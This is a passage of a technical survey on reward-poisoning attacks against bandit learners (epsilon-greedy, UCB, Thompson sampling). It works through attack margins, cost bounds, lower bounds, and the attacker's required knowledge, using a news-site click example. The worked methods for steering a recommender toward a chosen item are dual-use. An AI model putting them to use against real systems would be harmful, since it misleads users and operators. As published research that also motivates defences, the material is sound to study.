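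P·(Δ_i + Δ_0) = 2(Δ_i + Δ_0) + 9σ²·log T·(Δ_i/Δ_0² + 1/Δ_0).

As Δ_0 increases, the part with log T falls, while the rest rises by only twice the increase in Δ_0. Reducing the number of pulls therefore outweighs the larger change needed per pull until only a few pulls are left. The following table shows the example with different margins, with T still ten million.

| Margin Δ_0 | Upper limit on pulls | Pulls in the example | Upper limit on cost | Cost in the example |
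|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 582 | 560 | 669 | 588 |
| 0.1 | 147 | 143 | 188 | 157 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 36 | 58 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 4.25 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |

Doubling the margin from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the number of pulls to about a quarter. At margins of 0.5 or more, the learner pulls the better arm only once after the initial round, and raising the margin further only increases the size of that one change to the reward.

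For an attacker who doesn't know how long the learner will run, Jun and colleagues suggest a margin of the order of σ. The number of pulls is then proportional to log T, and the cost is of the order of

(Σ_i Δ_i + Kσ)·log T.

They note that this is slightly worse than the result for epsilon-greedy, where σ is multiplied only by √(log T). This compares growth rates, and in a particular case attacking UCB can require a much smaller total change to the rewards. On the news site, with σ = Δ_0 = 1/2, UCB would show each of the two better articles at most 126 times in a million visits, and the attacker would have to remove a total of about 130 from their rewards. Against epsilon-greedy with the schedule of Auer and colleagues, the total was about 4,100. However, the attack on UCB would leave both articles with an average reward of almost −0.5, which is impossible for a genuine click-through rate.

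### When the attacker knows the horizon

An attacker who knows T can choose a margin that lasts for the whole run. Jun and colleagues show that a margin of the order of σ√(log T) minimises the cost, which is then of the order of

Kσ·√(log T).

This follows from the index comparison. After the first altered pull, arm i has two recorded rewards, and its bonus in round T will be 3σ√(log T / 2). If the attacker sets Δ_0 to this value, the bonus can't exceed Δ_0 before the run ends. The learner therefore pulls each non-target arm at most twice, including the initial pull.

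In the example, this margin is 0.85. The attacker makes a single change of 4.95 in round 3 and then does nothing for the remaining ten million rounds. A margin of 0.5 would also have been enough, because the 2β(1) from round 3 adds another 0.62. The larger margin works without this extra protection, which an unusually high first reward from the target could use up.

The gaps now hardly affect how fast the cost grows. The attacker has to cancel the two rewards from each better arm, which adds about 2Δ_i per arm to the cost however long the run is. Only the margin depends on T, and it would rise from 0.85 to 1.12 if the run lasted a trillion rounds instead of ten million.

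An attacker who doesn't know the horizon T can use a large constant margin and do almost as well in any realistic run as one who does. With Δ_0 = 10σ, the learner can't pull a non-target arm a third time until about round 4.5 billion. In the example, the change in round 3 would be 5.25 instead of 4.95. The cost with a constant margin still eventually grows as log T, so Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could achieve √(log T) growth. Zuo later achieved this, up to log log T factors, with a margin that grows exponentially with the number of pulls.

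In the first version of their paper, Jun and colleagues concluded that, when T is known, an attack designed for a particular algorithm can be better than the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows the true means. That is true if the oracle attacker keeps the surplus η constant, but not if η grows like √(log T), which is the better choice for an attacker who knows T. In the published version, they say only that the costs of the UCB attack and the oracle attack match up to factors of log log T.

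The improved oracle attack also depends on the learner's algorithm. To calculate the right surplus, the attacker must know how quickly UCB's pulls of an arm decrease as the arm looks worse. An attacker who knows that the learner runs UCB, and for how long, therefore gains little from also knowing the true means.

### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on the same kind of two-armed problem as before, using δ = 0.05 and 100 trials of ten million rounds each. In one set of trials, they fixed σ at 0.1 and varied Δ_0. The attack cost fell as Δ_0 rose, as the theory predicts for margins that are not too large. In another set, they fixed Δ_0 at 0.1 and varied σ. For large t, the cost grew almost linearly with log t. With the margin fixed, more noise raises the attack cost sharply because the number of pulls depends on (σ/Δ_0)². Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the limit on pulls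 from 147 to 582.

In both sets, the attacker made large changes near the beginning, and the attack cost then grew slowly. Jun and colleagues explain that the first changes lower the other arm's average so much that the target has the higher index for many rounds. In the worked example, the change of 3.45 in round 3 has this effect. The later burst of pulls would be hard to see in an average over 100 trials, because it comes at a very different time in each trial.

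Under attack, the learner pulled the target arm in all but 2 of the ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. UCB's normal exploration would produce about that many pulls without the attack if the gap equals σ, since 9·log T is 145.

The text of the paper doesn't give the value of Δ_0 for this comparison. It is unlikely to have been 0.1, the fixed value from the second set of trials, because with σ = 0.1 the learner would then have pulled the better arm around 140 times by the end of most runs, nearly as often as it pulled the target without an attack. Δ_0 has to be about 0.23 or more for the better arm's bonus to stay below the margin for ten million rounds after only two pulls. The count of 2 therefore shows how well the attack works with a well-chosen margin. An attacker who sets Δ_0 equal to σ should expect many more pulls of the better arm in a run of this length.

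## Cheaper attacks and the least an attacker must pay

Jun and colleagues left open whether the cost of attacking UCB can grow as slowly as √(log T) when the attacker doesn't know T. They also gave no lower bound on the cost of attacking either learner, so successful attacks might have been possible at a much lower cost than theirs.

Zuo answered both questions in 2020. The final version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, appeared at AISTATS in 2024 and covers a third learner, Thompson sampling. An attacker who doesn't know T can succeed against UCB and Thompson sampling at a cost of about √(log T), and no successful attack's cost can grow more slowly. Against epsilon-greedy with the usual schedule, the cost must grow as log T.

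### Why fewer pulls make the attack cheaper

Zuo begins with a rough estimate. Suppose UCB has pulled arm i N times, and the attacker wants to prevent any further pull before round T. By then, the learner has pulled the target so often that the target's bonus is almost zero. Arm i's average must therefore be at least 3σ√(log T / N) below the target's. The arm's true mean is Δ_i above the target's, so the attacker has to lower the average by the sum of the two. Lowering an average of N rewards by some amount takes N times that amount in total, so the cost is about

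N·(Δ_i + 3σ√(log T / N)) = N·Δ_i + 3σ√(N·log T).

Both terms grow with N. With more pulls, the attacker needs a smaller distance but has to maintain it over more rewards. For a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the estimate is 2.1 with one pull and 111 with a hundred pulls. The attack on UCB that requires the smallest total change to rewards is therefore the one that leaves the attacker the fewest pulls to alter.

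An attacker who knows the number of rounds, T, can choose a margin large enough for the whole run. Zuo's attack gets nearly the same effect without knowing T by raising the margin each time the learner pulls a non-target arm again.

### A margin that grows with every pull

Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, Zuo's attacker makes the smallest reduction that satisfies

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)) − 3σ·exp(N_i(t)).

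This is the 2018 rule with 3σ·exp(N_i(t)) in place of Δ_0. N_i(t) includes the pull in round t, so the new term is 3σ·e, or about 8σ, after the arm's first pull. Zuo assumes that the learner pulls the target arm first. The attacker alters even the first reward from each non-target arm, which the 2018 attack on UCB does not do.

A lemma from the work of Zeng and colleagues on injecting fake records during a run shows how long each margin lasts. If an arm has N recorded rewards and an average at least 2β(N_K) + 3σx below the target's, UCB will not pull it again before round exp(N·x²), with probability at least 1 − δ. In Zuo's attack x is e^N, which gives these figures:

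| Pulls of arm i so far | Growing part of the margin | Earliest round for the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2σ | 1,618 |
| 2 | 22σ | about 10^47 |
| 3 | 60σ | about 10^526 |

With a constant margin, each pull multiplies the earliest round at which the next pull can occur by a fixed factor, but here it multiplies the logarithm of that round by more than seven.

Zuo's own proof uses a simpler and slightly looser count. An arm's bonus in round T is at most 3σ√(log T), however few pulls it has had. Once 3σ·exp(N_i) is at least that large, the learner can't return before the end of the run. This happens when

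N_i ≥ ½·log log T,

so the learner pulls each non-target arm at most ½·log log T times, rounded up. For a million rounds, ½·log log T is 1.3, which allows two pulls. The limit is still two for 10^23 rounds.

The cost follows as for the 2018 attack on UCB, with 3σ·exp(N_i) in place of Δ_0. Since N_i is less than ½·log log T + 1, exp(N_i) is less than e·√(log T). The attacker therefore subtracts from arm i, in total, at most

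N_i · [Δ_i + 4β(N_i) + 3e·σ√(log T)].

N_i itself grows only as log log T. Leaving out such factors and adding up the arms gives a cost of the order of

Kσ√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every T simultaneously, because the attacker never uses T and the clean averages stay within β of the true means in all rounds at once. The gaps add a fixed amount to the bound, whereas under a constant margin they are multiplied by log T.

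An attacker who doesn't know T sometimes raises the margin to as much as e times what the run requires, and sometimes has to deal with an extra pull. Zuo suggests that the remaining log log T factor comes from not knowing T. The first version of the attack grew the margin as 1.1^N instead of e^N, which reduces the overshoot but allows more pulls, up to 14 in a million rounds by the corresponding bound, though the growth rate in T is the same.

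### The running example

In the earlier example, the arms have means of 1 and 0, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and every reward equals its arm's mean. The learner pulls the target in round 1 and the better arm in round 2. The attacker needs a margin of 0.62 + 0.82 = 1.44, so it subtracts 2.44 from the better arm's reward of 1. The learner then pulls the target until about round ten billion. When the learner tries the better arm again, the attacker subtracts another 3.99, which keeps the learner on the target until about round 10^47.

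The learner first returns much later than round 1,618 because the target's average doesn't fall, which leaves the 2β(1) part of the margin intact. With noisy rewards, a high first reward from the target can remove some of that part. The learner would return within a million rounds only if that reward were more than three standard deviations above the target's mean.

On the news site, with σ = 1/2, if the target's first showing got no click, the attacker would record the first showing of each better article as about −7.3 clicks. UCB would then show each better article only once in a million visits. The attacker would change the rewards by a total of about 15, compared with about 130 for the 2018 attack with Δ_0 = σ.

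### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a random value for each arm from a distribution that represents how good the arm might be, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. In Zuo's version, the distribution is normal, centered on the arm's observed average, with variance 1/N_i. Draws for a rarely pulled arm vary widely, so it sometimes has the highest draw despite a low average. As the learner pulls the arm more often, its draws move closer to the average.

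The attacker again alters rewards only when the learner pulls a non-target arm, and keeps that arm's average below the target's by at least

2β(N_K) + 4·exp(N_i) + √(8·log(π²K/(3δ))).

The last two terms allow for unlucky draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, every draw in every round t stays within √(2·log(π²Kt²/(3δ))) of its arm's average. The attacker has to allow for a high draw from arm i and a low draw from the target in the same round, so it needs twice this distance, which is at most

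4√(log t) + √(8·log(π²K/(3δ))).

The exponential term in the margin covers the first part of this sum once the learner has pulled the arm ½·log log t times, just as it covers the bonus under UCB. The constant term covers the second part.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of pulls of each non-target arm again grows only as log log T. The attack cost is on the order of K√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i, plus a term that depends on K, σ and δ but not on T. The noise level doesn't multiply √(log T) here because the spread of the draws depends only on the number of pulls.

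### The experiments

Zuo tested both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards for a million rounds, using values of 0.1, 1 and 2 for both σ and the gap, and compared them with the 2018 attack on UCB. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the 2018 attack altered rewards by a total of 129.4 on average and the new UCB attack by 2.4, almost exactly the change in the running example. The attack on Thompson sampling altered them by 13.9. With σ = 2 and the same gap, the totals for the new attacks were 30.7 against UCB and 25.0 against Thompson sampling, so noise matters much more under UCB, as the bounds predict. No learner under the new attacks pulled the better arm more than twice in any trial.

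In a run of this length, most of the drop in attack cost from 129.4 to 2.4 comes from using a larger margin, not from making it grow. The costs of the 2018 attack fit a margin of only about σ in all nine settings, while a constant margin of 5σ would have reduced the cost to 4.25 in the noise-free example. Altering the first reward reduces the cost further, because the attacker never has to offset a genuine reward already on record. The growing margin matters mainly for the guarantee, which a constant margin can't give for runs of unlimited length.

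The Thompson sampling cost of 13.9 is lower than the stated attack would produce. With δ = 0.05, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the margin above requires a first reduction of about 18.7. The lower cost fits constants of 2.9 and 2 in place of 4 and √8, and Zuo's proof of the cost bound also uses these smaller constants.

### Three lower bounds

Zuo studies how much an attacker must change the rewards at minimum, in a setting with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed and where the better arm's mean is Δ above the target's. For each learner, Zuo proves that if the attacker stays within a certain budget and T is large enough, the learner still pulls the better arm in a fixed share of the rounds. Changes to either arm's rewards count toward this budget. The bounds hold even if the attacker knows T, and the proofs don't limit what else the attacker knows.

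| Learner | Attacker's budget | Pulls of the better arm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 | more than T/26 | 0.9 |
| Thompson sampling | Δ + 0.1√(log T) | more than T/10 | 0.81 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε_t = 2c/t | c·Δ·log T / 6 | more than T/4 | 0.8 |

An attacker whose budget is too small for the attack to succeed can still do a lot of damage. If a UCB learner pulls the better arm in just over T/26 rounds, it pulls the target arm in about 96% of rounds. The attack is not successful by the definition used here, because the better arm's share of pulls doesn't shrink as T grows.

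Suppose a UCB learner pulls the better arm at most T/26 times, and consider the last round t in which it pulls the target. After t it pulls only the better arm, so t must be in the second half of the run. In round t the target has the higher index, even though the learner has pulled it at least 25 times as often as the better arm and its bonus is less than a fifth as large. The better arm's average must therefore be below the target's by at least four fifths of the better arm's bonus, even though the better arm has the higher true mean.

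Only chance and the attacker can have produced this difference. Zuo allows for the largest plausible errors in both clean averages, which account for most of the bonus. The attacker must have supplied the rest, so with N_1 pulls of the better arm, the attack cost is more than

N_1·Δ + 0.22σ√(N_1·log t).

This has the same form as the rough estimate at the start and is smallest when N_1 is 1. Raising the target's rewards instead doesn't help, because the target's average covers far more pulls, so each change moves it less.

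The bound establishes the growth rate but is too low to use as a practical minimum. The factor is 0.22 instead of 3 partly because the proof covers values of N_1 up to T/26, where chance errors can be almost as large as the bonus. Subtracting 1 allows for the small difference between t and T, but a much smaller number would be enough. With a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the budget in the table is 0.08. The rough estimate of 2.1 is a better guide to what an attacker needs in the noise-free example, and Zuo's attack uses 2.44.

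**Epsilon-greedy.** Here Zuo considers the last exploitation round in which the learner pulls the target. If the better arm gets at most T/4 pulls, this round is also in the second half of the run. The learner compares only averages when it exploits, so the better arm's average must be below the target's. By then, the learner has very probably pulled the better arm at random at least ½·c·log T times. To hold down the average of N_1 rewards, the attacker must have spent more than

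N_1·(Δ − 2β(N_1)).

For large enough T, the error term 2β(N_1) is at most two thirds of the gap Δ. That leaves at least N_1·Δ/3, which is at least c·Δ·log T / 6. The 2018 attack changes rewards by a total of about c·Δ·log T in a long run, so a better attack could reduce that total only by a constant factor.

If the learner explores little, the proof applies only after a very long time. It requires about 59 expected random pulls per arm, which takes some 10^51 rounds under ε_t = 1/t, the schedule in the 2018 simulations. The attacker has to change rewards much earlier than that, though, because it must cancel the gap on whatever random pulls the learner has made.

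Under Thompson sampling, the learner's choice is random in every round, so comparing averages in one round isn't enough. Zuo instead tracks the probability that the learner pulls the better arm. With a budget of Δ + 0.1√(log T), the attacker can't push this probability below T^(−0.1) in any round between T/5 and T/2. Unless the learner is already pulling the better arm often, this leads to at least T^0.8 pulls of that arm by round T/2. The attacker's changes then have little effect on the average of so many rewards, and in the second half of the run the probability rises above 0.4 per round.

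### Exploring on a schedule or in response to rewards

The total change an attacker must make to the rewards differs because a large early loss affects each learner differently. Suppose an attacker subtracts 100 from the first reward of an arm whose mean is 1, while the target's mean is 0. Epsilon-greedy keeps pulling the arm at random, and each pull adds an unaltered reward of about 1 to its record. The arm's average rises to about −1 after 50 pulls and about 0 after 100, which matches the target's mean, so the attacker must start subtracting again. The total subtracted is the same whether the attacker offsets these pulls in advance or one at a time.

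Under UCB, the same loss makes the arm's average so low that the learner doesn't pull it, so no new rewards come in to raise the average. Thompson sampling behaves the same way, except that a pull is still possible, though extremely unlikely. In both cases, the attacker has to overcome only the uncertainty about a barely tested arm, which grows as √(log T).

In the running example, Zuo's attack on UCB changes rewards by a total of 2.4 over a million rounds and 6.4 over a trillion. Against epsilon-greedy with ε_t = 1/t, the expected total is about 7 over a million rounds and 14 over a trillion. The total rises with the amount of scheduled exploration, so Zuo's proposed defences keep exploring every arm. Zuo's growing margin keeps the total small only if the learner rarely returns to the non-target arms.

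The same contrast appears when an attacker can only add valid fake records to the log the learner starts from. When the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the best attack puts two thirds of its fake records on the target against UCB and Thompson sampling, but only half against epsilon-greedy. Zeng and colleagues explain why in an appendix. The attacker chooses a level ρ above the lowest possible reward, raises the target's average to ρ and keeps the other averages below it.

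Raising ρ by 1% takes about 1% more fake records for the target, whichever learner is attacked. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, it also cuts the fake records needed for the other arms by about 2%. Fake records for these learners lower both an arm's average and the learner's uncertainty about it, and the number needed falls as 1/ρ². Against epsilon-greedy the cut is only 1%, because fake records can't prevent random pulls and can only outweigh the genuine rewards those pulls bring in.

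### Whether UCB is the easiest learner to attack

In the first version of the paper, Zuo concluded that UCB is "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy, but had analysed only these two. Later results for Thompson sampling count against randomness as the explanation, since it is also randomised and the attacker needs to change rewards by a total of only about √(log T). The published version omits the remark.

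Attacking UCB does not always require less total change to the rewards than attacking epsilon-greedy. The change needed against epsilon-greedy depends mainly on the gap between the arms, while an attacker of UCB must overcome the exploration bonus even when the two arms are almost equally good. For a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, Zuo's attack on UCB changed the rewards by a total of 1.3 over a million rounds. The 2018 attack would need a total of around 1 against epsilon-greedy with ε_t = 1/t.

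Attacking UCB with only a small total change to the rewards also depends on the attacker being able to record an extremely low reward. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, studied a setting in which all rewards, including altered ones, must stay between 0 and 1. Their UCB learner gives arm i a bonus of √(8·log t / N_i), where N_i is the number of times it has pulled that arm by round t. If it has pulled an arm fewer than log t times, the bonus is more than 2.8, while the averages of two arms can differ by at most 1. The learner will therefore soon try the arm again, however low its recorded rewards.

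Rangi and colleagues prove that, once t is large enough (about 13,000 rounds with two arms), this learner has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. An attacker can't prevent these pulls, and genuine rewards from them would eventually reveal the better arm. If the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than log T by a factor of even a small power of log T, UCB's regret still grows more slowly than T. A total change of order √(log T) is therefore too small in this setting. A total of order log T is enough if the target's mean is above zero, so with valid rewards, the total change needed to attack UCB grows at the same rate as for epsilon-greedy with the usual schedule.

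## What the attacker must know about the learner

Liu and Shroff contrast their universal attack with the two 2018 attacks, which they say "require the knowledge of the algorithm". The 2018 paper by Jun and colleagues partly supports this, since its general attack procedure lists the learner's algorithm as an input. But Jun and colleagues also point out that their attacker does not know epsilon-greedy's exploration schedule, and their formula for attacking UCB does not contain UCB's exploration bonus. Liu and Shroff likewise say that their own batch attack on epsilon-greedy works without knowing the exploration rate.

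Papers on defences often assume a well-informed attacker. In *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024), the attacker has full knowledge of the environment and the learner, including its algorithm. This assumption is cautious, because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs to know so much.

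### What the formulas contain

The attacker may need to know a fact about the learner to calculate each change to a reward, or only to be sure that the attack will succeed, or only to keep the total size of the changes small. The following table covers the 2018 attacks and Zuo's attack on UCB.

| Knowledge | Used to calculate each change? | Needed for success? | Extra cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
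| Selection rule | Only to choose the margin | Yes, if the margin is 2β alone | Can exceed a thousandfold |
| That the learner uses plain averages | Yes | The proofs rely on it | Depends on the learner |
| Exploration schedule ε_t | No | No, if Σε_t grows more slowly than T | None |
| Constant in UCB's bonus | Only in Zuo's attack | No | More pulls to alter if the constant is large |
| Noise level σ | Yes | Only for the stated probability | Usually small |
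| Horizon T | No | No | Small with a large or growing margin |
| All earlier pulls and rewards | Yes | The proofs rely on it | Tenfold or more in the example of hidden data |

Knowing the exploration rate ε_t doesn't reduce how much the attacker has to change the rewards. The schedule for ε_t determines how many random pulls need their rewards altered, but the attacker can't prevent those pulls and would make the same changes without knowing the schedule.

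The derivation implicitly assumes that the learner uses plain averages. To calculate how far to lower a reward, the attacker multiplies the arm's average by its number of pulls, which gives the total reward the learner has recorded for that arm. This works only if the learner weights all rewards equally and the attacker has seen every one of them.

An attacker that acts only once needs to know more about the learner than an online attacker does. When Liu and Shroff edit a stored batch before a UCB learner's next update, they use the whole UCB index, including the bonus, in their calculation and leave almost no margin for error. An arm with fewer pulls than the target could overtake it if the true bonus were larger than the attacker thought, as could an arm with more pulls if the bonus were smaller. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues study an attacker that adds all its fake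 records before the learner starts, and they assume it knows the learner's policy, the horizon and the existing log. An online attacker can do without most of this knowledge because it sees the learner's next pull and can correct the arm's average again.

### Using one algorithm's attack on another

A reviewer of the paper by Jun and colleagues asked whether the learner could defend itself by choosing another algorithm. The attack costs below give a rough answer, calculated from the published formulas rather than measured in experiments. They use the running example of two arms with means 1 and 0, with σ = Δ_0 = 0.1, δ = 0.05, a million rounds, and every reward equal to its arm's mean. Epsilon-greedy explores with ε_t = 1/t. For the two randomised learners, the figures describe a typical run.

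| Attack and its margin | Cost against epsilon-greedy | Cost against UCB | Cost against Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy attack: 2β(N_K) | 7 | 144,000 | 230,000 |
| UCB attack of 2018: 2β(N_K) + Δ_0 | 9 | 130 | 1,300 |
| Zuo's UCB attack: 2β(N_K) + 3σ·exp(N_i) | 2,300 | 2.4 | 21 |

As explained earlier, a margin of 2β alone shrinks too fast to hold off UCB. The formulas also give the better arm's long-run share of the pulls. For large N, β(N) is close to 2σ√(log N / N), so the margin is about 4σ√(log T / N_K). UCB returns to arm i once that arm's bonus exceeds the target's bonus plus the margin. The two sides balance when

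3σ√(log T / N_i) = 3σ√(log T / N_K) + 4σ√(log T / N_K).

This gives N_i = (3/7)²·N_K, or 9/49 of the target's pulls, whatever the noise level. With two arms, the better arm's share of all pulls approaches 15.5%. After a million rounds its share is slightly lower, at 14.4%, because the constants inside β's logarithm make the margin slightly wider than the approximation. The attacker has to subtract slightly more than 1 from the reward on each of these 144,000 pulls. The attack fails because the better arm's share doesn't shrink as T grows.

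The failed attack can still do a lot of harm. On the news site, the 2% article would get about 75% of a million visits, and the attacker would change the other two articles' rewards by a total of about 9,900. The 2018 attack on UCB gets that article nearly all the visits with a total change of about 130. The failed attack does worse with more arms, because each non-target arm gets 9/49 as many pulls as the target. With ten arms, the target would get only about 40% of the pulls.

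The opposite mistake, using the UCB attack against epsilon-greedy, is much less serious. The attack keeps the other arms' averages further below the target's than necessary, so the proof that the target keeps the highest average still applies. The only difference is that the UCB attack leaves the first reward from each arm alone, so epsilon-greedy may exploit each better arm once before the attacker lowers its average. After that, the learner pulls these arms only at random.

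The attacker changes the reward by Δ_0 more than necessary on each pull, since a larger margin can't prevent random pulls. In the running example, this raises the total change to the rewards only from 7 to 9. On the news site, with the schedule of Auer and colleagues and Δ_0 = 1/2, it would raise the total from about 4,100 to about 57,600, because the learner shows each of the two better articles at random about 53,500 times. The total still grows only with log T, so the attack succeeds.

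Zuo's exponentially growing margin is a poor choice against epsilon-greedy, although Zuo uses it against both UCB and Thompson sampling and suggests that it "may act as a general attack principle". Epsilon-greedy keeps pulling non-target arms at random, and each of these pulls multiplies the growing part of the margin by e.

With ε_t = cK/t, the learner pulls each arm at random about c·log T times, so exp(N_i) is about T^c. The total change to arm i's rewards is then at least of the order of

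3σ·c·log T·T^c.

For c of 1 or more, this grows faster than T and the attack fails, although the learner still chooses the target arm in every exploitation round. Zuo's lemma for the epsilon-greedy lower bound shows that the number of random pulls is between 0.5c·log T and 2c·log T with high probability, so the exponential term is between T^(c/2) and T^(2c).

The schedule ε_t = 1/t corresponds to c = 1/2, where the total change to the rewards in a typical run still grows more slowly than T. Seven pulls in a million rounds, including the initial one, require a total change of about 2,300. The average over many runs would be around 800,000, because a few runs with unusually many random pulls require far larger changes than the rest. With c = 5, the total in a typical run would have nearly thirty digits.

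The three margins affect Thompson sampling much as they affect UCB. With the shrinking margin, it would pull the better arm about 23% of the time. With a constant margin, the better arm's chance of having the higher draw falls roughly like exp(−N_i·Δ_0²/2), so the number of times it is pulled again grows only with log T. A margin of 0.1 would allow about 1,200 pulls, ten times as many as under UCB. In the version Zuo studied, the spread of the draws doesn't depend on σ, so a margin equal to σ is too small when the rewards have little noise.

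The 2018 attack on UCB is the safest of the three if the attacker doesn't know which of these learners it faces, because it is the only one whose total change to the rewards stays logarithmic against all of them. Against any given learner, though, at least one of the other attacks needs a smaller total change.

### Wrong constants

UCB comes in several versions with different bonuses. Suppose the learner's bonus is bσ√(log t / N_i) instead of 3σ√(log t / N_i), and the attacker doesn't know b. The proof for the 2018 attack goes through unchanged, and the limit on the pulls of each non-target arm becomes

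N_i(T) ≤ 2 + (b²σ²/Δ_0²)·log T.

The attack succeeds for any fixed b. For rewards between 0 and 1, with σ = Δ_0 = 1/2, the limit over a million rounds is 126 pulls when b = 3. The original bonus of Auer and colleagues, √(2·log t / N_i), corresponds to b = 2.83 and gives a limit of 113. The larger bonus in the work of Rangi and colleagues corresponds to b = 5.66 and gives 444.

Such bonuses are riskier for the attacker when the actual noise is much smaller than the learner allows for. With σ = Δ_0 = 0.1, Auer and colleagues' bonus corresponds to b = 14.1, and the limit rises to about 2,800 pulls. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a larger margin.

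Zuo's margin uses the constant 3, but a wrong value there has little effect. If the learner's bonus uses b instead, the limit on pulls becomes ½·log log T + log(b/3), rounded up, so doubling the bonus adds at most one pull per arm.

A wrong guess at the horizon similarly does little harm to the attack. Suppose the attacker uses the constant margin 3σ√(log T / 2) with T set to a million, and the learner runs for a trillion rounds. The logarithm doubles, so the learner can return to an arm that has up to three pulls instead of one, which raises the limit from two pulls per arm to four. The horizon matters more for an attacker who adds fake records only once. In the simultaneous attack that Zeng and colleagues designed for UCB, the number of fake records depends on log T, and the guarantee that the learner stays away from the other arms ends at round T.

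The noise level σ is in every formula because it determines β. If the attacker underestimates σ, the target's average may fall further than the margin allows. The proof still gives a finite bound on this risk if the estimate is more than about 71% of the true value. Below that, the sum of the error probabilities over all pull counts diverges.

An attack that underestimates σ can still succeed in the long run. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error in an average of N rewards eventually stays below about σ√(2·log log N / N), while the margin β shrinks more slowly, like √(log N / N). Any positive estimate of σ therefore eventually makes the margin wide enough. Until then, the learner may sometimes exploit another arm, and the attacker has to lower that arm's average again.

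Overestimating σ is safe and often requires little total change to the rewards. If the attacker in the running example assumed ten times the true noise, it would subtract about 7.2 instead of 1.6 from the better arm's first reward under epsilon-greedy. In a typical run, almost all later random pulls would then need no further change, and the total subtracted would still be about 7. The total would be higher if the learner explored again within the first few rounds. When rewards have known limits, half the range is always a large enough value for σ.

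### Rewards the attacker has not seen

Both 2018 attacks start when the learner does, but Zeng and colleagues point out that many systems give the learner historical data to begin with. Suppose the learner in the running example has already recorded 1,000 genuine rewards from each arm, perhaps in an A/B test, and the attacker mistakes the first pull it sees for the learner's first.

The attacker may be unable to start, because its formulas use the target arm's average reward and a UCB learner with this much data would almost never pull that arm on its own. We therefore assume that the attacker has seen one reward from the target.

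After n visible pulls of the better arm, the attacker keeps the average of those n rewards at a margin m below the target's. The learner's real average for the arm also includes the 1,000 earlier rewards, so it is

(1,000 − n·m) / (1,000 + n).

The target's mean is 0, so the target comes out ahead only if n·m is greater than 1,000.

The UCB attack eventually outweighs the hidden rewards because its margin never falls below Δ_0 = 0.1. At that margin, it needs at least 10,000 pulls to do so, and somewhat more to overcome the bonus. In a million rounds, the learner pulls the better arm about 10,900 times and the attacker changes that arm's rewards by about 12,000 in total, compared with 130 without hidden data. Most of this total is a one-off amount that doesn't grow with T, so the attack still succeeds.

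An attacker who had read the earlier data could do the same with a single change of about 1,140. That is more than the total change an attack from scratch would need, because the attacker must cancel 1,000 good rewards. However, one change is enough, because the learner's bonus for an arm it has tried 1,000 times is smaller than the margin. Zeng and colleagues describe the same two opposing effects of clean data in their offline setting, but they analysed only small clean logs.

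The epsilon-greedy attack does much worse because its margin shrinks. After 10,000 pulls of the target, 2β is about 0.014, and it takes 73,000 altered pulls of the better arm to outweigh the hidden rewards. After 100,000 pulls of the target, it takes about 210,000. The target can lead for a while, but on the next random pull of the better arm, the attacker lets in a reward because it wrongly judges that the target will stay ahead, and the better arm retakes the lead. The learner then exploits that arm until the attacker has altered enough rewards for the new, smaller margin.

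The required number of altered pulls grows roughly with the square root of the target's pulls, so the better arm's share eventually approaches zero, but in this example it could stay above 1% for more than two billion rounds.

The learner may also keep receiving genuine rewards that the attacker can't alter, for example from customers who found a product through search rather than the recommendation system. Zeng and colleagues consider this case for their attack with fake records. If the number of genuine rewards grows more slowly than T, the attacker can compensate and still succeed. If it grows in proportion to T, the attack cost may have to grow in proportion to T too.

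Missing information harms the attacker less when the attacker knows it is missing. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a player who steers a UCB learner by first making the target look attractive and then letting its payoff fall. A player who sees only the learner's choices still knows the pull counts exactly. If the player also knows how rewards are generated, it can estimate the averages and use a confidence interval in place of each unknown one. The first phase then takes longer, because the player must wait until the target is ahead even in the worst case the intervals allow.

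*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) describes an attacker that never sees which arms the learner pulls. The attacker first sets the rewards of all arms to 0, then sets the target arm's reward to 1 and all others to 0, and then stops interfering. Because it can't watch the learner's choices, it depends more than an observing attacker on knowing the algorithm in advance, which it needs to decide how long the first two phases should last. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, these phases lasted 34 and 66 rounds against both UCB and Thompson sampling, and 150 rounds each against epsilon-greedy. The attacker also has to know or estimate the target arm's mean reward.

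### Medians, discounting and restarts

Xu and colleagues call a learner "mean-based" if its choices depend only on each arm's average reward and number of pulls, and if it favours arms with higher averages. Extra pulls of an arm that doesn't look best must also never make the learner more likely to choose it. They prove that for every mean-based learner with low regret, there is a bandit problem in which an attacker can cause regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, while changing rewards in only a vanishing share of those rounds. Epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling are all mean-based.

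The 2018 formulas depend on the learner using plain averages, because the attacker relies on a large early reduction in reward to keep the average down. With other kinds of estimate, that reduction may have much less effect or none.

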